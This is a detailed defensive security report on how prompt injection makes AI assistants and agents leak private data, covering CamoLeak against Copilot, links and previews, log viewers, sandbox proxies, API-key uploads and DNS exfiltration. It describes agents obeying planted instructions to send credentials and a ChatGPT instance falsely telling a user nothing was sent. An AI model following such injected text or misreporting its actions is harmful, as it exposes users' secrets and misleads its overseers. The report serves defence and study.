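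Copilot's answers could include images, but only from addresses that GitHub's CSP allowed and Camo accepted. Copilot could not sign an address containing stolen text, so Mayraz got signed addresses beforehand from a public GitHub service that converts markdown into a web page and signs any outside image addresses in it. He obtained a valid Camo address for each letter and symbol, all leading to his own server, and included the set in his hidden instructions. Copilot then spelled out the secret as a row of images.

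To leak Maria's alarm code, Copilot would have displayed the images for 7, 3, 9, 1, 1 and 4. Camo would have verified all six signatures and requested the six invisible images from the attacker's server. The 2017 reasoning failed because Copilot could read the code and choose an image for each digit, so no single address had to contain the whole code. Radware's ZombieAgent used prepared addresses against ChatGPT in the same way.

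A browser may keep a copy of an image and not request it again, so the attacker could have missed repeated characters. Mayraz had Copilot add a random number to the end of each Camo address, which made every request look new. Camo still accepted these addresses, so its signature evidently did not cover the added part. Rejecting addresses with anything added would have been a reasonable precaution, but an attacker could still have prepared several signed addresses for each character.

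In one test, Copilot leaked the description of an unpatched security flaw from a private project. In another, it searched the victim's code for "AWS_KEY", a likely label for an Amazon cloud password, and sent out what it found. Legit Security rated CamoLeak 9.6 out of 10, perhaps partly because Mayraz could also control Copilot's answers and make it recommend a malicious software package.

GitHub fixed CamoLeak on August 14, 2025, by removing all images from Copilot Chat, and Legit Security published the attack on October 8. Removing images closed this channel without changing the domain list or Camo, which people still needed for ordinary pages. Users of a programming assistant probably lost little without images. Removing them did not address links, and Mayraz had shown that Copilot could also put private code in a link for the user to click.

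GitHub had repaired a simpler leak in another version of Copilot Chat a year earlier. That version ran inside the code editor Visual Studio Code and loaded images from any address. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes how instructions in a source file made Copilot Chat send parts of the conversation to an outside server. Rehberger reported this on February 25, 2024, and GitHub confirmed a fix on June 12. He concluded that the program no longer displayed markdown images. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, describes the fix as a block on images from untrusted domains. Either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack, but only removing images completely would also have stopped one like CamoLeak. GitHub left images working in Copilot Chat on its website for another fourteen months.

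GitHub could have kept images by making each signature valid for only one page and one reader. A Camo signature proves that GitHub's software signed an address, but not for which page or reader. If GitHub had included both in the calculation, the signatures Mayraz obtained for himself would not have worked in a victim's chat. GitHub made a similar change in late 2016 to the secret codes that its web forms use to recognise genuine submissions. A code had previously worked for every form in a user's session, and GitHub restricted each one to a single form so that a stolen code would be nearly useless. If GitHub did this for images, Camo could no longer give every reader the same address for a picture. GitHub would also have to make sure that no software signed the addresses Copilot wrote.

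### What makes a domain safe to permit

A permitted domain is safe only if no outsider can write data to it through a permitted request, read its request logs, acquire it later, or make it redirect or forward a request elsewhere. Superhuman's list failed because outsiders could write to a form on `docs.google.com`, and Salesforce's failed because an outsider could buy a domain on it. In GitHub's case, Camo forwarded requests to an attacker's server.

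Many well-known services fail this test. Google made the mistake with its own domain in 2023, when its Bard assistant could load images from any address under `google.com`. Willison, in *Hacking Google Bard*, notes that anyone can run a small program on `script.google.com`, and an attacker could use one to collect data. Willison also points out that Antigravity, Google's programming tool, permitted its browser by default to reach `webhook.site`, a service that shows its users the requests sent to an address they create. Developers use the service for testing, which may be why it was on the list, but an attacker could use it to receive stolen data.

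| Entry on a list | What an outsider could do there |
|---|---|
| `docs.google.com` | Collect data in a form |
| `*.google.com` | Run a program that records requests |
| `www.google-analytics.com` | Record events in an account and read them |
| `*.gravatar.com` and `*.wp.com` | Have a request forwarded to any site |
| `*.amazonaws.com` | Rent storage and read its log |
| `webhook.site` | Read every request to an address they create |
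| `my-salesforce-cms.com`, after it expired | Buy the domain |
| `camo.githubusercontent.com` | Have requests forwarded through addresses signed in advance |

Companies probably trusted most of these services because they are large and reputable. But a service that rents space to the public gives honest customers and attackers addresses under the same domain. Permitting only one customer's address is much safer. For example, Talkative's *CSP Website Settings* asks businesses that use its chat software to permit one named storage area under `amazonaws.com`, not the whole domain. Outsiders can't read that area's logs unless Talkative lets them. The ownership condition still applies, because another customer might be able to claim the name if Talkative gave it up.

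Whether a domain is safe to permit also depends on what the assistant can do there. Rehberger could not read GitHub's logs, and opening a page on GitHub does not publish anything, but an agent that can submit forms there could post the data publicly. GitHub had considered this risk by the end of 2016. Its policy let pages submit forms to its text-sharing service, and the company worried that an attacker could insert a form that saved a page's secrets there.

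### Looking after a list

A safe list of permitted domains can become unsafe even if nobody edits it. The Salesforce domain expired, and Gravatar had a feature that GitHub did not know about. A company therefore needs a record of who owns each permitted domain, why the product needs it and when the registration ends. Software can check registration dates every day and warn staff well before a domain expires. These checks would have cost Salesforce very little. Its list also included names such as `slack-imgs-gov-dev.com`, which look like addresses for test systems, and staff could easily overlook the expiry of a domain they rarely use.

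When a product stops using a domain, the product's owner should remove it from every list of permitted domains before letting the registration lapse. Old copies of a program may still permit the domain, so it can be sensible to keep renewing it for some years. The annual fee is trivial compared with the harm a leak could do.

Expiry dates are easier to monitor than new features on someone else's service. A company can't expect Google to announce every new way of sending data to `docs.google.com`, but it can test each entry on its list by opening an ordinary account on the service and trying to receive a harmless marker through a permitted request. It should repeat the test when the service changes or the assistant gains a new ability. After an attack on the AI of Notion, which makes note-taking software, PromptArmor advised the company to make sure that its image server could not redirect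 a request past the CSP.

Removing an entry is often harder than finding it. GitHub (2016) says its first policy had to trust several domains so that existing pages would keep working, and the company spent almost three years changing those pages and tightening the policy. Google Analytics was easy to remove from the image list. GitHub's pages were already sending some data to Google through scripts, and a small configuration change moved the rest there, under a separate part of the CSP that an inserted image could not use.

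## Links that wait for a click and programs that open them unasked

Google's Gemini does not display outside images, so it needs no list of safe image domains. Its answers can still contain links, and a link's address can carry the same private data as an image's. The data leaves only when someone or something opens the link. Vendors have mostly let the user decide whether to open it, and several have declined to treat a leak that needs a click as a security flaw. But many programs, including messaging apps and the tools developers use to read their logs, open links or load images automatically.

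### What Google and Microsoft declined to fix

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes separate rules for images and links. Google considers Gemini immune to EchoLeak's zero-click image leak. Gemini checks links against Safe Browsing, Google's list of sites known to be dangerous, and replaces any listed address with "suspicious link removed".

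A site gets onto such a list only after someone has recognised it as malicious. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* points out that an attacker can register a new domain and have the assistant put the user's data in a link to it, behind words such as "click here". If Maria had used Gemini, her summary could have ended with a link offering the full fire regulations, and clicking it would have sent the alarm code to the attacker.

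Checkmarx reported this to Google on October 5, 2025. Four days later, Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". But its reply gave a different reason, arguing that the flaw was too minor to track as a security bug and that its reward programme covers only flaws that "substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data". That is hard to reconcile with Google's decision in April 2025 to pay a bounty for a leak that also ended in a "Click here" link. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) describes how a malicious web page added searches to the visitor's history. Gemini read the history to personalise its answers, followed the planted searches as instructions, and could leak the user's location and saved memories. Google rolled back the model. It may have taken this leak more seriously because the way in was new.

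Checkmarx reported to Microsoft that Copilot Chat could leak data without a click. In the demonstration, Copilot Chat requested an image from an outside server and sent along a key for Anthropic's Claude from a developer's working environment. Microsoft closed the report on November 4, 2025 without a fix. It said the attack required several unusual user actions, did not work reliably everywhere, and came with warnings. Microsoft also assumes that developers review and trust the code they choose to run. Since Microsoft would not fix the zero-click leak, Checkmarx did not expect a fix for links that need a click either.

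Google has a fair case that a complete fix is infeasible. Gemini answers questions about mail, and mail is full of links to invoices, shared files and meetings, each with a long, unique address. OpenAI's test, which warns about addresses its crawler has not seen on the public web, would flag most of them. Google could instead permit a link only if its exact address appears in the mail or page that Gemini read. An attacker could still plant many links and have the model choose one, but a single click on a prepared link reveals little, and Maria is unlikely to click a second. This rule would also stop Gemini from composing useful links, such as a map search for a street address in an email.

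Checkmarx calls Google's answer acceptable but objects that it leaves users to manage a risk they don't know about, and wants Google to warn them. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* advises people to "avoid clicking links from untrustworthy sources". This helps little with a link in Gemini's own answer, because the user sees Gemini as the source. The advice also doesn't mention that a click can leak part of the conversation.

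### Ways to present a link

A chat page can show a link's full address instead of hiding it behind link text. Maria might then notice her alarm code at the end of `log.attacker.example/?c=739114`. She would be less likely to notice it in Base64, where it becomes `NzM5MTE0` and looks like the tracking codes in ordinary newsletter links. The full address mainly helps her judge the domain, but a familiar domain may host an attacker's form, as `docs.google.com` did in the attack on Superhuman.

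Redacting a link takes the decision to click it away from the user. Gemini redacts addresses on a list of bad sites, while Salesforce redacts every address that is not on a list of good ones. Only Salesforce's method blocks an attacker's new domain, because the domain is not yet on either list.

A confirmation page lets the user decide after the click. Google uses one in Colab, its service for writing and running code in shared notebooks. According to Embrace The Red, Colab puts `https://www.google.com/url?q=` in front of every clickable link, so a click first opens a Google page where the user can choose whether to continue. Google skips this step for its own domains, so Rehberger's example of a harmful link leads straight to a Google Meet call. A link to an attacker's Google Form would presumably do the same. Tenable observed Gemini sending links through a google.com address too. This also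 lets Google check the address again at the moment of the click, when its list of bad sites may be hours or days newer than the answer.

A page can also display addresses as plain text, so that users have to copy them into the browser. Google's Vertex AI studio, a site for trying out models, has rendered neither links nor images since a 2023 repair. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, Google confirmed the report that led to the repair, about an image leak, within 22 minutes. Having to copy an address prevents accidental clicks and lets users see it first, but doesn't make an encoded secret easier to recognise. This suits a developer's test page better than an assistant that people use to find things on the web.

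### How often people approve

Full addresses, confirmation pages and copying all depend on the user stopping to look. The largest body of evidence on whether people do comes from browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings in May and June 2013. Users continued past 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the type of threat. For certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot verify a site's identity, they continued past 33% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

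Design may account for part of that gap. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning and then remembered the user's choice, while Chrome required one click and repeated the warning on every visit. Accuracy probably mattered too, since nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, but many certificate warnings were for harmless sites with faulty settings. Akhawe and Felt also found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw often. A link warning might work as well as a malware warning if it appeared twice a year, but if it appeared for every invoice in Maria's mail, she would soon treat it the way Chrome users treated certificate warnings.

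A notice does less than a page that interrupts the user. In a real phishing test, *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) compared people who opened an email that had a security cue with people who opened one that didn't. The cue reduced the share who clicked by about a quarter, from 48.9% to 37.2%.

Agents ask for permission much more often than browsers display warnings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the software replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about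 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. But the low stakes can't easily explain the difference between early and late prompts, because the stakes were the same throughout. People do read some dialogs, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan describes what the user will get, while a permission prompt often shows a command that the user can't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports about agents. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

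Showing users fewer approval prompts does not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or sending information, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who had to approve every action, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Four rules per person implies a group of 35, who faced 245 unrequested actions in total. Of these, 148 went ahead, including 133 that participants had personally approved.

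People may be more or less likely to heed a warning about private data in a web address than these results suggest, because Yan's agent overreached without an attacker and Anthropic's testers judged commands rather than links. But even the best browser result would leave a company exposed. If an attacker showed such a link to 50 employees, and each had a 9% chance of continuing past the warning, the chance of at least one continuing would be 1 − 0.91⁵⁰, or about 99%. A confirmation page is still worth having because it can protect most of the 50, but the attacker will usually still get data from at least one.

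Refusing may not end the attack either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies permission. It also found that people who approve repeatedly may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so a vendor should not stop asking for permission because a user has approved many requests.

### ChatGPhish

A warning is also less persuasive if the link seems to come from the assistant itself. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on May 29, 2026, describes an attack on ChatGPT that relied on this. Permiso's researchers added instructions to a web page, opened it in Firefox and used the browser's command to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a correct summary, then added an alert about a new device on the user's account, with a link to the researchers' site. The alert had the same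 formatting as the rest of the answer, and nothing indicated that its text came from the page. Permiso does not blame Firefox, which only passed the page's content to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's site also loaded images from addresses in the page, including one behind a link-shortening service. The researchers' server recorded the user's network address, browser type, the time, and sometimes the page the request came from. It received nothing from the conversation, because the researchers had written the image address beforehand and ChatGPT did not add to it. The leak was much smaller than the one Rehberger reported in 2023, but an attacker could still learn from it that a particular person had read a particular page. Permiso did not report having ChatGPT choose among several prepared images, a method that could have encoded private data.

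OpenAI had published its rule about public addresses four months earlier, and Permiso does not explain why these images still loaded. They may have loaded because ChatGPT treated the text from Firefox as part of the user's own message, since the rule allows any address the user has entered.

One of the images was a QR code. A user who scans it opens the address on a phone, so the desktop chat never shows a confirmation page, and a filter on the office computer can't inspect the request. Software that checks the links in an answer would also have to read the images. Gemini avoids the problem by refusing outside images.

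Permiso reported the attack on April 29. OpenAI could not reproduce it from the first description. After Permiso sent a fuller one on May 1, OpenAI classed the report as not applicable and later as a duplicate. Permiso's timeline mentions no fix. Permiso recommends a clearer separation between web content and the assistant's own words. Labeling each link with the page it came from would provide some of that separation. It would also help against data theft, because an address the model had just composed would have no source page.

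### Messaging programs that open links first

A confirmation page can't help if a program has already opened the link. Messaging apps open links to make previews, and people increasingly use these apps to talk to agents such as OpenClaw. In 2026, PromptArmor set up a site where people could test their own combinations of agent and app. If an agent posted a link to the site and the app made a preview, the site logged the request and the data in it. Visitors could then report which agent and app produced the log entry. OpenClaw in Telegram leaked data with its default settings.

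Many other combinations leaked too. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio. According to Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack*, Teams with Copilot Studio was the most frequent, followed by Discord with OpenClaw and Slack with a bot for the programming tool Cursor. Claude in Slack and OpenClaw in WhatsApp were less vulnerable. The ranking depends on which combinations visitors tried, so it can't show which is most dangerous. But OpenClaw and Slack each appear in both a leaky pair and a safer one, which suggests that the result depends on both the agent and the app.

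The remedy in Telegram is one line. OpenClaw's documentation confirms that previews are on by default and gives the setting that turns them off:

```
{
  channels: {
    telegram: { linkPreview: false }
  }
}
```

PromptArmor found that data stopped reaching its site after this change. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, passes on a similar tip from Rehberger for Slack. An app that posts a message can set `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false, which stops Slack from previewing the links in it. The settings must be included with each message, so a developer who adds them to ordinary answers but forgets them in scheduled reports, for example, leaves those reports exposed.

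Both settings turn a zero-click leak into a one-click leak, because the link stays in the message and someone can still click it. Neither setting applies if Maria pastes the agent's answer into another chat, where the app may make its own preview. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to offer a preview setting for each chat or channel, which would cover every agent that posts there, including those whose developers don't know about the problem.

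Removing dangerous links before posting would work across apps. But by default, OpenClaw posts a partial answer in Telegram and edits it as the model writes, so a check that runs on the finished answer could come too late, as it did in SearchLeak.

### A blocked image in the developer's log

An application can also block an attack and still lose the data later. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrates this with a mock application that helps a bank verify new customers. The application combined six sources about a customer, including one with hostile text from the web. The model followed that text and wrote an image address on the attacker's domain, ending in the customer's personal and financial details. A second model, which reviewed answers before display, recognised the attack and blocked the answer.

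The image loaded only when a developer opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, and loading it sent the customer's details to the attacker. No measure inside the application could have prevented this, because its content security policy (CSP) applied only to its own pages, and removing the image from the displayed answer did not remove it from OpenAI's log.

A successful defence can lead to the review that causes the leak. PromptArmor shows an answer from the search assistant Perplexity that was oddly empty after software had stripped out a malicious image. A user might well mark such an answer as bad, which in many products sends it to a developer for review.

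PromptArmor found the same fault in the preview windows where developers test new agents, assistants and chats on OpenAI's platform. The fault was also in a starter application that OpenAI gives developers to build on, so they could unknowingly carry it into their own products.

PromptArmor submitted its report on November 17, 2025 and answered four rounds of follow-up. Bugcrowd, which screens such reports for OpenAI, closed it as not applicable on December 4 without OpenAI having seen it. After PromptArmor published the flaw, OpenAI confirmed it. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI reopened the report and said a fix was under way. Six days later, it published the rule about public addresses.

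### Covering every program that shows the answer

Protections also differ between Google's products. Gemini refuses outside images, but Antigravity, Google's programming tool, displayed them. 0DIN reported a leak through Antigravity and had the agent write the image in five formats at once, since only one had to work. Gemini's protections for images and links did not apply to its browsing tool. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes how the tool could so open an outside address containing the user's saved information and location without asking for confirmation.

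Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, notes that the messages Microsoft's agent sent to its own users could leak OneDrive download links. These links work without a further login, so an image address of ordinary length could give an attacker a whole file. In ReLeak, Microsoft's background software opened a link in a document that Copilot had saved.

A control on the chat page protects only people who read the answer there. The vendor therefore has to trace where each answer can go, including phone apps, messages, saved files and logs, and make sure a control covers every program that may later display or process it. For programs the vendor doesn't run, such as Telegram, it can remove or disable unapproved addresses before the answer leaves its servers. Developers investigating an attack need to see exactly what the model wrote, so the log viewer can instead show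 the full markdown as plain text, with no pictures or clickable links.

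## Network limits for agents that run code

Rules on a chat page don't cover agents that write and run their own programs. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent all edit code, install software and run tests, often with access to passwords and private files. Their vendors therefore offer limits on outbound network access for the programs these agents start.

An exercise inside Anthropic shows why preventing data theft can't depend on the model's intentions. In February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt included routine setup steps, along with instructions for Claude Code to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had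 entered the instructions, there was no hostile web page or document for a classifier to detect. A network limit that blocked the outside address would have stopped the credentials from being sent in all 24 cases.

### Closed networks, proxies and phases

The strictest limit is to block all network access. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that the sandbox where Microsoft 365 Copilot runs code has no network access, but Cato got data out of it in the ReLeak attacks. Blocking the network is also inconvenient, because most software projects depend on packages, which are ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python).

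The cloud version of Codex avoids this problem by splitting each job into two phases. Setup scripts first install the packages with full internet access, and the agent then works offline. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the passwords and keys configured for the job are available during setup, but OpenAI's software removes them before the agent starts. A hijacked agent therefore has neither the keys nor an internet connection. This doesn't protect against a malicious package, which can run its own code during installation, when the keys and the connection are still available.

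A proxy is less strict. Claude Code's optional sandbox gives a program no direct route to the network. The program has to ask a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and makes connections on its behalf:

```
1. The program asks the proxy to connect to a named host.
2. The proxy compares the name with the allowed and denied domains.
3. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks up its numerical address.
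4. If the name leads only to local addresses, such as the user's
   own machine, the proxy refuses.
5. Otherwise, the proxy opens the connection and passes data along.
```

The proxy can read the name of the host but not what the program sends there, because web traffic is normally encrypted and the proxy does not decrypt it by default. Anthropic warns in its documentation that this allows domain fronting, which uses large hosting networks that serve many customers' sites from the same machines. A program can ask the proxy for a permitted site on such a network, then name another customer's site inside the encrypted request. The proxy checks only the first name, so the data goes to the second site unless the hosting network rejects the mismatch. A company can prevent this by running its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

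Proxies can also have ordinary bugs. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* mentions a demonstrated bypass of Claude Code's sandbox that used a null byte, a character that some software treats as the end of a piece of text. If the check and the code that makes the connection treat a hostname as ending at different points, a forbidden hostname can pass as a permitted one.

Codex users can also limit the request method. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally fetch information, and blocks methods such as POST and PUT, which submit it. The setting would stop the attack in OpenAI's example, where a bug report gets Codex to post the description of the latest code change to an outside site. It would also stop a program from publishing stolen data as an npm package, which a domain check alone would miss because npm takes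 uploads at the same domain that serves downloads. But a GET request can carry data in its address, as the request to a Google Form did in the Superhuman attack. The setting therefore blocks bulk uploads, but small amounts of data can still leak to a permitted domain whose logs an attacker can read.

### Current defaults

The three vendors' documentation describes quite different starting points:

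| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer | Codex in the cloud | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network limit on by default | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What programs can reach once it is on | Nothing until someone approves a domain | Nothing | Everything during setup, then nothing | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list |
| When a program needs more | Usually a prompt to the user | A prompt to the user | The user changes the job's settings | The request fails and a warning appears |
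| Not covered | Web tools, MCP servers | Web search | Setup scripts | MCP servers, setup steps |

MCP servers are add-on programs that connect an agent to other services through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

Codex has the strictest defaults. Even its web search normally reads pages from an index that OpenAI maintains, so a search doesn't contact the attacker's site. But a user who turns on network access for local programs gets unrestricted access, because the proxy that enforces a domain list is a separate feature that is off by default.

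Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and Claude Code relies on permission prompts until the user turns it on. Sandboxed commands can run without asking, which Anthropic says reduced permission prompts by 84%. But if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, and if the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside, usually after asking the user. A saved permission can remove the need to ask, so a developer who once allowed every use of `curl`, a program that sends web requests, has also allowed it to run outside the sandbox with no network limit. Administrators can change the settings to prevent these retries and to make Claude Code refuse to start without the sandbox.

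GitHub allows more by default. Its recommended list covers package registries for a dozen or so programming languages, operating-system packages, certificate authorities and test browser downloads. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that made the request. The warning may help a reviewer recognise an attack, but in a public project anyone can read it, and the address or command might contain the secret. GitHub cautions that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

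An agent that can edit the list of permitted domains can add any domain it wants to reach. Claude Code's sandbox therefore prevents programs from changing its settings files, and Codex keeps its settings folder in each project read-only. Claude Code's protection depends on its file limits, so if a user turns those off and keeps only the network limit, a program can rewrite the settings and give itself more access the next time it runs.

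### One address, two possible recipients

In October 2025, Johann Rehberger examined a new feature that let Claude's chat product use the network when it ran code. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed a short list of domains, starting with `api.anthropic.com`, the address other companies' programs use to reach Claude. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, network access was on by default for certain plans.

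A program that contacts this address identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that belongs to one customer's account. Anthropic's file service stores each uploaded file in the account whose key was sent with the request. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how a hostile document supplied the attacker's key and made Claude save the user's latest conversation as a file, then upload it to the attacker's account. One upload could hold 30 MB, thousands of times more than a web address can.

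| | A legitimate upload | The attack |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | `api.anthropic.com` | `api.anthropic.com` |
| Function | Store a file | Store a file |
| API key | The user's | The attacker's |
| Who can read the file | The user | The attacker |

The two requests differ only in the key, which determines who receives the data. Listing a more precise address would not have helped, because every customer uploads files to the same address. When Rehberger sent ChatGPT data to a Microsoft storage account, the address included the account's name, so a list could have permitted one account and refused the rest. Here, only the key identifies the account, and it is inside the encrypted request. The software has to decrypt the request and check the key, or block the domain entirely.

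The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt. Claude then refused it repeatedly, partly because a visible API key in the document looked suspicious, until he surrounded the malicious code with harmless code. He reported the flaw on October 25. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside its reward programme, then acknowledged on October 30 that this had been a mistake. The first classification overlooked the network rule, which let the upload through every time Claude complied. Rehberger suggested restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account.

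The flaw remained in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork runs on the user's computer and can read a folder the user selects. It executes code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and network connection. Two days after the launch, PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In its demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a Word file disguised as a "skill", a set of instructions that teaches Claude a task. People share such files online. Hidden text in this one made Claude upload the largest document it could find, a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account. No step required the user's approval.

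PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, leaked customer records in another test. Anthropic had advised Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions and not give it access to sensitive files. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic also encouraged people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and that ordinary users can't be expected to recognise an attack. If Maria had asked Cowork to sort her building projects, then to catch the attack she would have had to notice one upload command among the others and know that the key in it wasn't hers.

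### Anthropic's repair

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to update Cowork's virtual machine within days. The fix, which Anthropic described in May, is a new proxy inside the virtual machine. It intercepts traffic to `api.anthropic.com` and passes on only requests that carry the token Cowork issued for that session, so a request with the attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, which could have opened a route like the ones through Bing and Teams.

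Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers can't detect where a request began, so they can't distinguish Cowork uploading a file with the attacker's key from the attacker uploading it.

Anthropic concludes that adding a domain to an allowlist gives an agent access to the functions that domain offers. When Anthropic allowed its own domain so that Cowork could use the model, it also allowed uploads to any customer's account. It adds that the standard parts of its sandboxes, which other companies have tested for years, held up in this and other incidents, and that the proxy it had built itself failed.

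The repair is easy to apply to Anthropic's domain because Anthropic issues the tokens and knows which one to expect. GitHub and npm also let anyone with an account upload data to a shared address, and Rehberger suspected that other entries on the default list had the same weakness. An optional feature in Claude Code comes close to a general remedy. It gives programs in the sandbox a placeholder instead of a real key, and the proxy swaps in the key only in requests to chosen hosts, so a hijacked program can't steal it. The program can still send files to those hosts with a key that the attacker supplied, because the proxy doesn't filter the rest of the request. If the proxy also rejected requests to those hosts that used any other key, it would block this route, as Cowork now does for Anthropic's own domain.

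Anthropic describes this repair only for Cowork. Rehberger's attack was on the chat product, whose code runs on Anthropic's servers, and it is unclear whether the same check now applies there. A program that gained full control of Cowork's virtual machine might also get around a proxy inside it. The virtual machine's network limit doesn't cover everything Cowork does. Web search and web fetching bypass it, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*. Anthropic has also moved the agent and local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, mainly because a fault in the machine used to make the whole product unusable.

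### How a domain-name lookup carries data

A sandbox that blocks every connection can still leak data through DNS lookups, because looking up a name such as `739114.attacker.example` sends that name, and any data in it, to the attacker's name server.

A name can have at most 253 characters, with no more than 63 between dots. Capital and small letters count as the same, so programs usually encode data with 32 different characters, each worth five bits. The space in one lookup is therefore:

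```
Longest possible name                        253 characters
Minus ".attacker.example"                    −17
Minus three dots to divide up the data        −3
Space for data                               233 characters

233 × 5 bits = 1,165 bits, or about 145 bytes
```

An API key normally fits in a single DNS lookup. An email of 10,000 plain characters takes 69 lookups, and a 30 MB file takes about 207,000. This makes DNS much better suited to stealing passwords and summaries than whole folders. Large transfers are also easy to spot in a network log because they produce a flood of long, random-looking names, whereas a single such name is much less conspicuous.

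Rehberger used this method against Claude Code in May 2025. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before running most commands, but not those on a list of supposedly safe ones. Rehberger found the list in the program's code and had Claude search it for commands that an attacker could abuse. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Claude picked out `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig`, which are network diagnostic tools that look up names. Hostile text in a source file then made Claude Code copy an API key from the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords, into a name for `ping` to look up. Claude refused the most direct requests and domains well known from security testing, but it accepted Rehberger's own domain.

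Anthropic received the report on May 26 and had a fix by June 6. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) rates the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-55284, at 7.1 out of 10 and attributes it to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Amazon's programming assistant had the same leak. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* reports that Amazon fixed it but apparently did not plan to issue an advisory or a CVE number, so people with old versions might never have learned they needed to update.

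Rehberger advised Anthropic to require approval for the four commands. Doing so closes the route he used, but a test script or almost any other program can also look up a domain name. Checking a command against a safe list before it runs covers only the command's text, which may not reveal what the program will do, whereas a limit at the edge of the sandbox applies to the program's actual traffic.

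OpenAI had limited network access from ChatGPT's code sandbox but left DNS lookups working. Check Point Research showed that these lookups could leak data, using a customised ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms, it sent the patient's name and its assessment to the researchers' server. The user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, and ChatGPT said no. Check Point Research thinks the model didn't recognise the lookups as a transfer because it assumed that the sandbox couldn't send data out.

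The channel also worked in reverse, because the attacker's name server could put a command in its reply to a lookup. The researchers used this to control the sandbox remotely, and their commands never passed through the model or its safety checks. OpenAI had found the underlying problem before it received the report. The Hacker News (2026) reports that there is no evidence of malicious use.

To block this channel, the software has to check a name before sending it to any resolver. Claude Code's sandbox now does this. Programs inside it can't use UDP, the protocol that normally carries lookups, and the proxy looks up a name only after finding it on the list. It would refuse `739114.attacker.example` at step 2, and the attacker's name server would receive nothing. If the proxy did the lookup first, the name could reach that server before the refusal. OpenAI's proxy for local Codex programs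 uses a lookup to detect names that lead to private machines, but OpenAI does not specify whether the proxy checks the list first. If a sandbox needs its own resolver, it should resolve only permitted names.

### Fetch tools outside the sandbox

Most coding agents also have a built-in tool for opening web pages, and it often runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code's WebFetch follows its own permission rules, so the list of domains that sandboxed programs can reach doesn't restrict it. But if a developer saves a rule that lets WebFetch open a site, such as one with documentation, Claude Code also lets any sandboxed program connect to that site and send data there.

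Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* describes a flaw in Claude Code versions before 2.1.163 that let WebFetch open any address on `huggingface.co` without asking for permission. Anyone can publish AI models on that site, so the exemption also covered pages that an attacker controlled.

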